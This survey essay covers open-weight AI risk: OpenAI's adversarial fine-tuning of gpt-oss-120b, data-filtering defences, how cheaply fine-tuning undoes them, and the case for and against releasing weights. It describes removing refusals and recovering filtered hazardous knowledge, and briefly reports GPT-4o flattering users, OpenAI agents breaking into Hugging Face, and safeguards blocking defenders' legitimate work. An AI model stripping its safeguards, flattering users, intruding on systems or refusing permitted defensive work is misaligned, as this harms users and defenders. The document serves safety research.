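In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers attacked the larger model before its release. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe prompts, which measures the released version and not what an attacker could turn it into.

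The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialist data and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the refusals, which cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% with no loss of general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

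One point of comparison for the result was OpenAI's internal "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, so o3 served as a reference point. The other reference points were three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

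| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
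| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but would not advance them much.

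Training for cybersecurity achieved less. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored better than o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any exercise without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general problems such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be practical on a private copy of some software but would be conspicuous on a live system.

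The researchers also checked whether data filtering had helped. OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved several collections of biology text. It had not made that reduction for its closed model o4-mini. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally on biology and general tests, so the reduction had no visible effect. This is weak evidence against stricter filtering, because OpenAI had removed only part of the biology text and the two models may differ in other ways.

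OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

### What the gpt-oss test left open

OpenAI let outsiders examine its method before the release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations and later published its assessment. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations. But the review was narrow. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not assess whether releasing the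 weights was a good idea.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability in biology. OpenAI said it had fixed internal criteria in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain its reasoning. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold because it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, missing it only on ProtocolQA. By July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Concluding that gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 therefore seems to have left little room for error, and outsiders could not check how much.

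Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training sets were fairly small, the model had only basic tools, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models' worst case and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This last omission strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little risk beyond those models, but not the claim that it was below the High threshold.

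They also warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

It is unclear whether another open-weight developer has since published a worst-case test of its own model on this scale. Support for worst-case testing has grown, however. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with the developer Z.AI, call testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety form that would record whether testing has confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and, if known, how much training that takes.

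Outsiders can run some of these tests after a release, though by then the weights are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports such tests of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. Some of the capability that the filtering was meant to remove could still be recovered from the model's internal representations without fine-tuning.

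### What a lower bound is worth

Every result in this section covers only the attacks that somebody tried. If $H(A)$ is the harm a model can do after attack $A$, and doing nothing counts as one of the attacks, then

$$H(\text{untouched model})\;\le\;\max_{A\ \text{tried}}H(A)\;\le\;\max_{A\ \text{feasible}}H(A)$$

A developer wants to know how dangerous attackers could make a model, but tampering tests measure only how dangerous it becomes under the attacks tried. The objection to these tests is that the gap between the two is unknown, so a reassuring result may persuade a developer to release a model that somebody later makes dangerous. TAR shows that the gap can be large even when careful people run dozens of attacks. It can also grow after release, because attackers gain better data and tools every year while the published weights stay the same and can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues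 put gpt-oss-120b's downloads at more than three million a month.

Testing a model only as released gives a worse estimate of what attackers could do with it than also testing it after fine-tuning. On the long questions about creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the expert baseline of 20%.

The reply makes a convincing case for running the tests, but there is still a danger of trusting them too much. A high score after tampering is strong evidence that a model is dangerous to release, because the testers have already produced the dangerous version. A low score is weaker evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how hard the testers tried. A low score on OpenAI's test deserves more weight than most, because few attackers in 2025 could match the company's staff, methods or budget.

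Engineers handle a similar uncertainty by designing a building for several times its expected load, a practice that Che and colleagues cite as a model for AI testing. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to set lower capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no later control can make up for a mistake. Neither work establishes how large the safety margin should be. A test that models one attacker working alone may also lead developers to set the margin too low. METR points out that OpenAI's test did not cover the case where a biology company extensively retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model without paying for any of the training.

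## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

If a test before release shows that attackers can recover hazardous knowledge from a model, the developer has few good remedies, because suppressing that knowledge after training has rarely worked for long. Data filtering avoids the problem by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Why ignorance should outlast suppression

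By Deeb and Roger's definition, a model has fully lost a fact when its weights share no information with that fact. Suppose that $Y$ is a hazardous fact, $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the text left after filtering, and $\theta$ is the finished model's weights. Training calculates the weights from the kept text and from random numbers that have nothing to do with $Y$, so

$$I(\theta;Y)\le I(D_{\text{kept}};Y)$$

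If hazardous text is filtered out before training, the weights can't hold more information about a hazardous fact than the remaining text does. Suppressing the knowledge after training sets no such limit, because the model has already learned from the hazardous text.

The limit is useful only if several premises hold:

- The knowledge comes from a fairly small body of text that a filter can recognise.
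- The filter misses very little of it. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray French phrases in English documents, an example that Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use to show how little text a model may need.
- The remaining text doesn't imply the missing facts. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of evidence, and they leave open whether hazardous abilities could arise that way from text a filter has approved.
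- An attacker can't easily supply the missing material, either through further training or in the prompt.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

In Deep Ignorance, the most thorough public test of the idea, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. They used the WMDP papers and questions, which are meant to be harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous knowledge. Their filter has two stages:

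1. A keyword list picks out suspicious documents. A language model extracted scientific terms from about 15,000 threat-related papers, and the researchers dropped those that were common in ordinary biology, leaving 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks.
2. A small language model, trained as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads what the keyword list has flagged. The filter removes a document if any part of it scores above a threshold.

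About 91.6% of the pretraining documents passed the keyword stage, so the slower classifier had to process only the rest. The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keywords flag, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final training phase on higher-quality text. The weak version uses the classifier in that final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

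Building the filter and running both stages on all of the text took about $2.6\times10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the $3.14\times10^{22}$ used to train one model. The share should fall for larger models, since the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model trained on it.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models reached that total by training on a little of the remaining text more than once. Before any attack, the models scored as follows on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

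| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the researchers hid the options and measured the probability a model gave each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better when the options were listed together, perhaps because some wrong answers look wrong even to someone who knows no biology. In the original benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question, but subtler clues may remain.

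They then fine-tuned the models on the threat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The longest earlier attempt that they found to extract hazardous biology from a model this large ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. These models also did better in every comparison except one, an attack on internal activations that raised their scores when the answer options were visible.

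### What the attack costs

The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. At $5 per chip-hour, those 34 chip-hours cost $170. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 17 hours as the total for all four fine-tuning runs, so a single full run would take about 10 chip-hours and cost about $50.

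Their reading is more plausible. One run needs about $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations, assuming six operations per weight per token. If the chips completed four runs in 34 chip-hours, they would have worked at about 40% of their rated speed, which is normal, rather than the roughly 10% implied by a single run.

The data could cost an attacker far more than the training run. The WMDP team spent $200,000, which is 4,000 times the price of the run, but that also paid for expert-written questions, so the comparison overstates the protection filtering gives. The attack used published papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and the WMDP team shares the collection with researchers who apply. For this stand-in knowledge, the attacker's main obstacle is knowing which papers matter. The obstacle should be greater for truly dangerous material, which may be unpublished or recognisable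 only to an expert.

It is also unclear whether the $50 would be enough to recover the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues say the 10,000 steps are enough, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood that much training. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, an attacker would have to spend more, though ten times as many steps would still cost only about $500. Repeating the same papers for the extra steps might add little, in which case the attacker would need new data.

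### When the attacker supplies the text

A model that wasn't trained on a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

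Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to find an answer even when the prompt contained it. They also resisted example questions in the prompt and attacks on their activations better than models with filtering alone. But none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned them and also supplied text containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could search for and read the same text. This is fair when the answer is in one paragraph. But a more capable model could also explain a long technical document or combine several, which the test did not measure.

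The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by training them on hazardous papers rewritten to contain errors. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers still familiarised the models with the subject, which made the correct options easier to guess.

All these results come from one subject and one model size. The models had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size, so even the unfiltered model was only 18 points above guessing on the main test.

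### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents also removes the harmless text in them, and the documents that remain may still contain a few hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while leaving biology intact. Small models can learn medicine well enough for researchers to measure how much is lost. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

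A classifier labels each token as medical or not using the text on both sides of it, so it can distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. Training can then use either loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also excludes them from the loss, but replaces them with a placeholder in the input.

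To express the effect, the researchers compared computing costs. Let $C$ be the computation spent on training a filtered model, $L$ its loss on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. Then

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

After full training, the largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Document filtering slowed learning about 30 times at the same model size. Both slowdowns grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not lower scores in other subjects.

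Fine-tuning on medical text teaches a model medicine much faster than general pretraining does, so an attacker doesn't need 7,000 times more compute. To match the unfiltered model, the largest models needed 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Under every defence, larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the size of the pretraining run, and the decline was steepest for RMU.

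The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers added random labelling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can remove more text and rely on a larger model to learn the harmless subjects from what is left, but the extra filtering makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

### Suppression during pretraining

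Filtering leaves a model's behaviour on the missing subject to chance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use some of the removed documents as negative examples. They too chose medicine, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. After taking out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, they interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step on the most medical of the removed ones. In simplified form, that step is

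$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{med}}$ is the model's prediction loss on those documents, $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$ sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to improve prediction, so adding it makes prediction worse. This technique tends to damage finished models. Glarou and Jaggi tentatively attribute its success during pretraining to the ordinary steps in between, which may keep supporting the harmless abilities.

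The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

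DETER required about three times as many tokens as document filtering with the smallest model and twenty times as many with the largest. The trend is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind and changed the strength of both DETER and token filtering for the largest model.

In absolute terms, every defence took little compute to undo. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning on them takes about $1.3\times10^{16}$ operations, or a little over two minutes on a chip that performs $10^{14}$ a second. Undoing document filtering alone takes about six seconds on the same chip.

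DETER also has side effects. With the largest model, it raised loss on biology questions by 0.59 over the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. DETER's lead was also smaller on medical questions than on medical text. By the end of a longer attack, token filtering kept loss on those questions as high as DETER did.

Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token filtering takes nearly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two. The two studies removed different amounts of text, and their largest models differ in size, so neither ratio is a reliable general estimate.

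### Protein models

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as text models learn from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution, as with Evo 2. To measure the effect, Maiwald and colleagues trained models with the established ESM-2 design, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

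Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely affected their predictions of non-viral ones. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral sequences widened with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by almost the same amount in both cases.

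The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. With the largest model, one family accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, and filtering hardly changed the mutation predictions for some other families. A developer who relied on the average could believe that the model performed poorly on viruses it still handled well.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance at every size. The table gives the compute this took for the hardest group of viruses, in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

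| Weights | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

The last figure corresponds to between $47 and $79. Part of the increase comes from larger models needing more operations per token. The 3-billion-weight model needs 4.1 times as many as the next smaller model, which is enough to explain the whole rise between them. The evidence that larger models also needed more data is clear only at the smaller sizes.

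Most of the missing sequences are in public databases, so an attacker here doesn't face the difficulty of obtaining data that might deter someone working with a text model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable by itself, and suggest controlling access to the models or the data.

### What model size changes

| Study | Weights | Knowledge lost as models grow | Fine-tuning needed to restore it as models grow |
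|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | One size only | One size only |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | More | Less, as a share of pretraining |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | No clear trend on medical questions | Slightly less with document filtering, about five times more with DETER |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | More | More, though still under $80 |

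The results in the last column seem to conflict, possibly because the studies set up their training differently. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, whereas the two medical studies trained larger models on more general text, which may have made the missing subject easier to learn. Text and proteins may also behave differently.

All of these models are much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 17 times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in much larger models, which might learn a hazardous subject from the few documents the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

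### Why toxicity is different

In 2025, Maini and colleagues, in their work on safety pretraining, and Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind gradient sealing) trained models on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the results, some prompt attacks worked better on the filtered models than on unfiltered ones, even after both had gone through safety tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' filtered models themselves and found them no more consistent at resisting harmful fine-tuning.

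Li and colleagues concluded, more surprisingly, that toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to detoxify later. Both teams suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. This fits findings cited by Rathi and Radford that models pretrained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognising it. If a model represents insults clearly, later training can target that representation.

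That explanation must be incomplete, because filtering did work for biology. O'Brien and colleagues think it holds for propensities but not for precise knowledge, and a rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the documents it targets, and a particular technical fact appears in 30 of them. The chance that the filter removes all 30 is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, and otherwise one or two usually remain. If the same filter is applied to a million abusive documents, it will miss about 20,000, far more than a model needs to pick up an insulting tone.

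Even a perfect filter would leave a model with the components of harmful behavior. Insults consist mostly of ordinary words, and a model trained on novels, news and arguments learns how people express contempt. Complying with a harmful request draws on the tendency to answer questions, which developers want the model to have.

Rathi and Radford also trained their medically ignorant models to decline medical questions and answer others. The models trained with medical tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in mistaken refusals. Rathi and Radford think a model can do this by distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar vocabulary, which is easy when a whole subject is missing from the training data. Consistent with this, their filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text but were poor at distinguishing neurology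 from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Relying on unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't work for toxicity, because nearly all of the words also appear in harmless training text.

The filtering method also matters. After document filtering, the models declined harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. A developer who wants a model that lacks hazardous knowledge and also refuses appropriately can't assume that every filtering method will work.

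A developer may therefore do better to leave some toxic language in the training data and train the model how to respond, though this helps only while an honest operator runs the model.

### Knowledge lost to honest users

Filters remove a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the Deep Ignorance keyword list flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. That share was probably much lower in the real training data, where such documents are rarer. The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining data. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be threat-related, it removed 0.94%. If those ratings were correct, about nine in ten of the documents removed by the keyword list alone were harmless.

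The filter barely lowered the models' general scores, but broad benchmarks are a poor measure of how useful a model is to specialists. A vaccine developer, for example, needs the virology that such a filter targets. They could fine-tune the released model on the relevant papers at about the same modest cost as an attacker. The protection therefore depends on suitable text being harder for attackers to find than for vaccine researchers.

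A company that keeps its weights private has better options. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can use documents in its prompt, so a company could give approved users access to a specialist database. With open weights, nobody can decide which users are approved.

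### Fields that serve attack and defence

Hazardous knowledge is harder to filter out in computer security than in biology. The same report on a software flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it, and a filter can't determine from the text alone who will use it. An attacker can also put the details of a newly discovered flaw into the prompt, and a model that programs well may be able to write code to exploit it.

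Biology has some natural boundaries. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the effect stayed largely within those families. It is still unknown whether offensive hacking has a similar boundary. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for such subjects, because the concern is how a model uses its knowledge rather than whether it has any. They still consider filtering the safer choice for now, because attackers can easily undo safeguards added after training.

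### The censorship objection

A method that keeps one subject out of a model's training data can keep out others. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that AI safety researchers are also building tools for censors. They rate data filtering as the deepest form of control they examine, since a model can't reproduce information it never received unless somebody supplies it later. It is also the most demanding, so they worry about the companies that train large models and the governments that can compel those companies.

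Their main evidence comes from China, where the law requires AI output to reflect "socialist core values". They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information out of their training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords, much like the first stage of the Deep Ignorance filter. Control over published text can also affect models that nobody set out to censor. They also cite studies in which some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the available text in that script is heavily controlled.

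Governments censored by keyword long before research on hazardous biology, but that research makes censorship more precise. A censor who can remove single phrases with little damage to the rest of the model no longer has to give up a capable model to get a compliant one.

The objection is especially relevant to open weights. If a developer has only trained a model to refuse political questions, anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals, so this kind of censorship has limited effect. Removing refusals doesn't restore history that was filtered out of the training data. People who know what is missing can add it back through fine-tuning or the prompt, and text about a well-known massacre is much easier to find than good data on pathogens, at least outside the country that censors it. But users who have never heard of an event won't think to ask about it.

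Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they call for competition between models, better audits, public education and more reflection by researchers on how others might use their methods. Audits of filtering would require developers to disclose more than they do now. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering for harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Full disclosure would be risky, because the removed documents would give an attacker a convenient training set. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out, so outsiders can examine the method but can't check every filtering decision.

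## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

A developer has to finish filtering data, safety tuning and testing how well the model resists tampering before it publishes the weights, because afterwards it controls only its own copy. Until then, it can still delay the release, restrict access or keep the model private.

### What a developer can take back

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response. After watching early use for two days, staff changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

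OpenAI's pre-launch tests had mostly looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and it released the update. The problem became clear only in ordinary use. A developer that missed the same problem in an open-weight model could not withdraw the update from anyone who had downloaded it.

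Three months later OpenAI published gpt-oss and acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. A developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep using the flawed one, and Tse and colleagues point out that the fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

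A closed model can be opened later, but an open one can't be closed. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out. Let $B$ be the benefit of a release, $H$ the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous, $p$ the chance that it is, $d$ the chance that a waiting period would reveal the danger, and $c$ the cost of the delay. If the danger comes to light, the developer avoids $H$ and gives up $B$, so waiting is worthwhile when

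$$p\,d\,(H-B)>c$$

Suppose $B$ is 100, $H$ is 2,000, $p$ is 2% and $d$ is 30%. Immediate release has an expected value of $100-0.02\times2{,}000=60$, but waiting is better if the loss from delay is less than $0.02\times0.3\times1{,}900=11.4$. The developer of a closed model has less reason to wait, because it can launch, learn from real use and withdraw the model if necessary.

### The argument from marginal risk

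An irreversible release does no harm if the model gives attackers nothing new. Supporters of a release therefore usually argue from marginal risk. If $S$ is the set of tools people already have and $R(S)$ is the harm to expect from them, the marginal risk of a new model $m$ is

$$\Delta R=R(S\cup\{m\})-R(S)$$

The argument runs as follows:

1. People who want to cause harm can already use open-weight models, closed models and web search.
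2. A developer is responsible only for the harm that these tools would not have caused anyway.
3. The release brings benefits that existing tools do not.
4. A developer should release a model if its benefits exceed the harm it adds.
5. Tests show that this particular model adds little harm.
6. The developer should therefore release it.

Tse and colleagues accept much of this. Citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, they write that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss after finding in tests that it was only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology.

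The first premise treats existing open-weight models, closed models and web search alike, though they are quite different tools. An existing open-weight model is the fairest comparison because an attacker can alter it just as freely. A closed model of equal ability is less useful to attackers, who have to get past its refusals and guards without getting their account banned. Web search finds documents but doesn't explain them or adapt them to a particular plan. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

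The third premise is also hard to quantify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, so it had to infer the benefits from related work, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. A developer who says that the benefits exceed the added risk is therefore comparing two rough guesses.

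### The case for open release

Releasing the weights benefits researchers mainly by letting them check a developer's claims. TAR's designers published the defended model, which let Qi and colleagues show that the defense was weaker than reported. Some research on how models work internally also needs the weights, which commercial interfaces don't provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

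Open weights also let people use AI without sending their data to anyone. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can train one for themselves. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that is neutral on the question overall, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. Otherwise, people can use it only as long as they follow a company's rules. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* considers government restrictions on open models a greater danger to innovation and liberty than the models themselves.

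The third argument is about competition. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, cites his company's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the money. He sees the safety debate as partly a fight over this money. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI products to Chinese open-weight models. Companies on Krikorian's side have commercial interests too. Nvidia, which signed a public letter for open models in July 2026, sells the chips that run them.

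In the letter, more than 70 companies argued mainly that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading closed models, but the safeguards mistook their work for an attack and blocked it. The investigators used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, instead. This is only one case, but it shows that closed models' safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, a problem that misuse tests don't measure. Closed developers can reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos, a model with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. Organisations that haven't been approved by the day of an attack would still face it.

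Krikorian also doubts that closed models give society much control. He argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people its critics worry about were never customers. The second claim goes too far, since CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. But he is right that a company can't revoke access to somebody else's open model, and a banned user can switch to one. Bans are therefore most useful when the best open models are much less capable than the closed model.

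### Small steps and a moving baseline

One objection to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases add up. If $S_0$ is the set of tools available today and $S_n$ the set after $n$ further releases, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(S_i)-R(S_{i-1})\big]=R(S_n)-R(S_0)$$

The added risk from each release can be acceptable even when the total is not. If twelve releases by different developers each raise the risk by 5%, the risk ends up about 80% higher ($1.05^{12}\approx1.80$).

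Supporters of open release can reply that one developer who holds back removes only one of the twelve steps. That is a good answer for a developer acting alone, but a weaker one for a government or a group of developers who could agree to limit the total. Supporters can also reply that society adapts, so the same tools do less harm in later years. Tse and colleagues agree that open models can help defenders prepare, provided that defences improve faster than attackers gain new capabilities. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A developer could also compare each new model with models from a fixed past date to show the accumulated change.

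The baseline also moves with every release. If two developers finish equally dangerous models, the second to publish adds almost no risk beyond what the first already added. The least cautious developer therefore sets the standard for the rest. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss for relying on "a moving target" and on internal rules, without external oversight. METR did review OpenAI's test method, but not the decision to release. Özcan and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

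The reply is that attackers already have the earlier models, so withholding the second model would deprive honest users without protecting anyone. This reasoning is sound for the second release, but it does not justify the first. The first developer can argue at most that someone else would soon have published a similar model, in which case the early release makes the harm start sooner. If attackers would cause harm at a rate of $h$ per month and a rival model is $L$ months away, the early release adds about $hL$ of harm. This amount depends heavily on $L$ and on whether the rival model is ever released.

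A third objection is that developers often compare the wrong versions of their models. Downloaders can remove refusals, so the comparison has to assume that they will. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards of an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". They still matter for people who never change the defaults, but a developer assessing deliberate misuse should take his view and compare an altered version of the new model with altered versions of existing ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests did this only in part, because they altered the new model but not the existing ones. The best reply to this objection is that removing a model's refusals does not restore knowledge it never learned, so good data filtering can lower the marginal risk of even the altered version.

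### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long a capability stays under some company's control, and how long defenders have to prepare for attackers who can use it without supervision.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The 8-point difference is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months.

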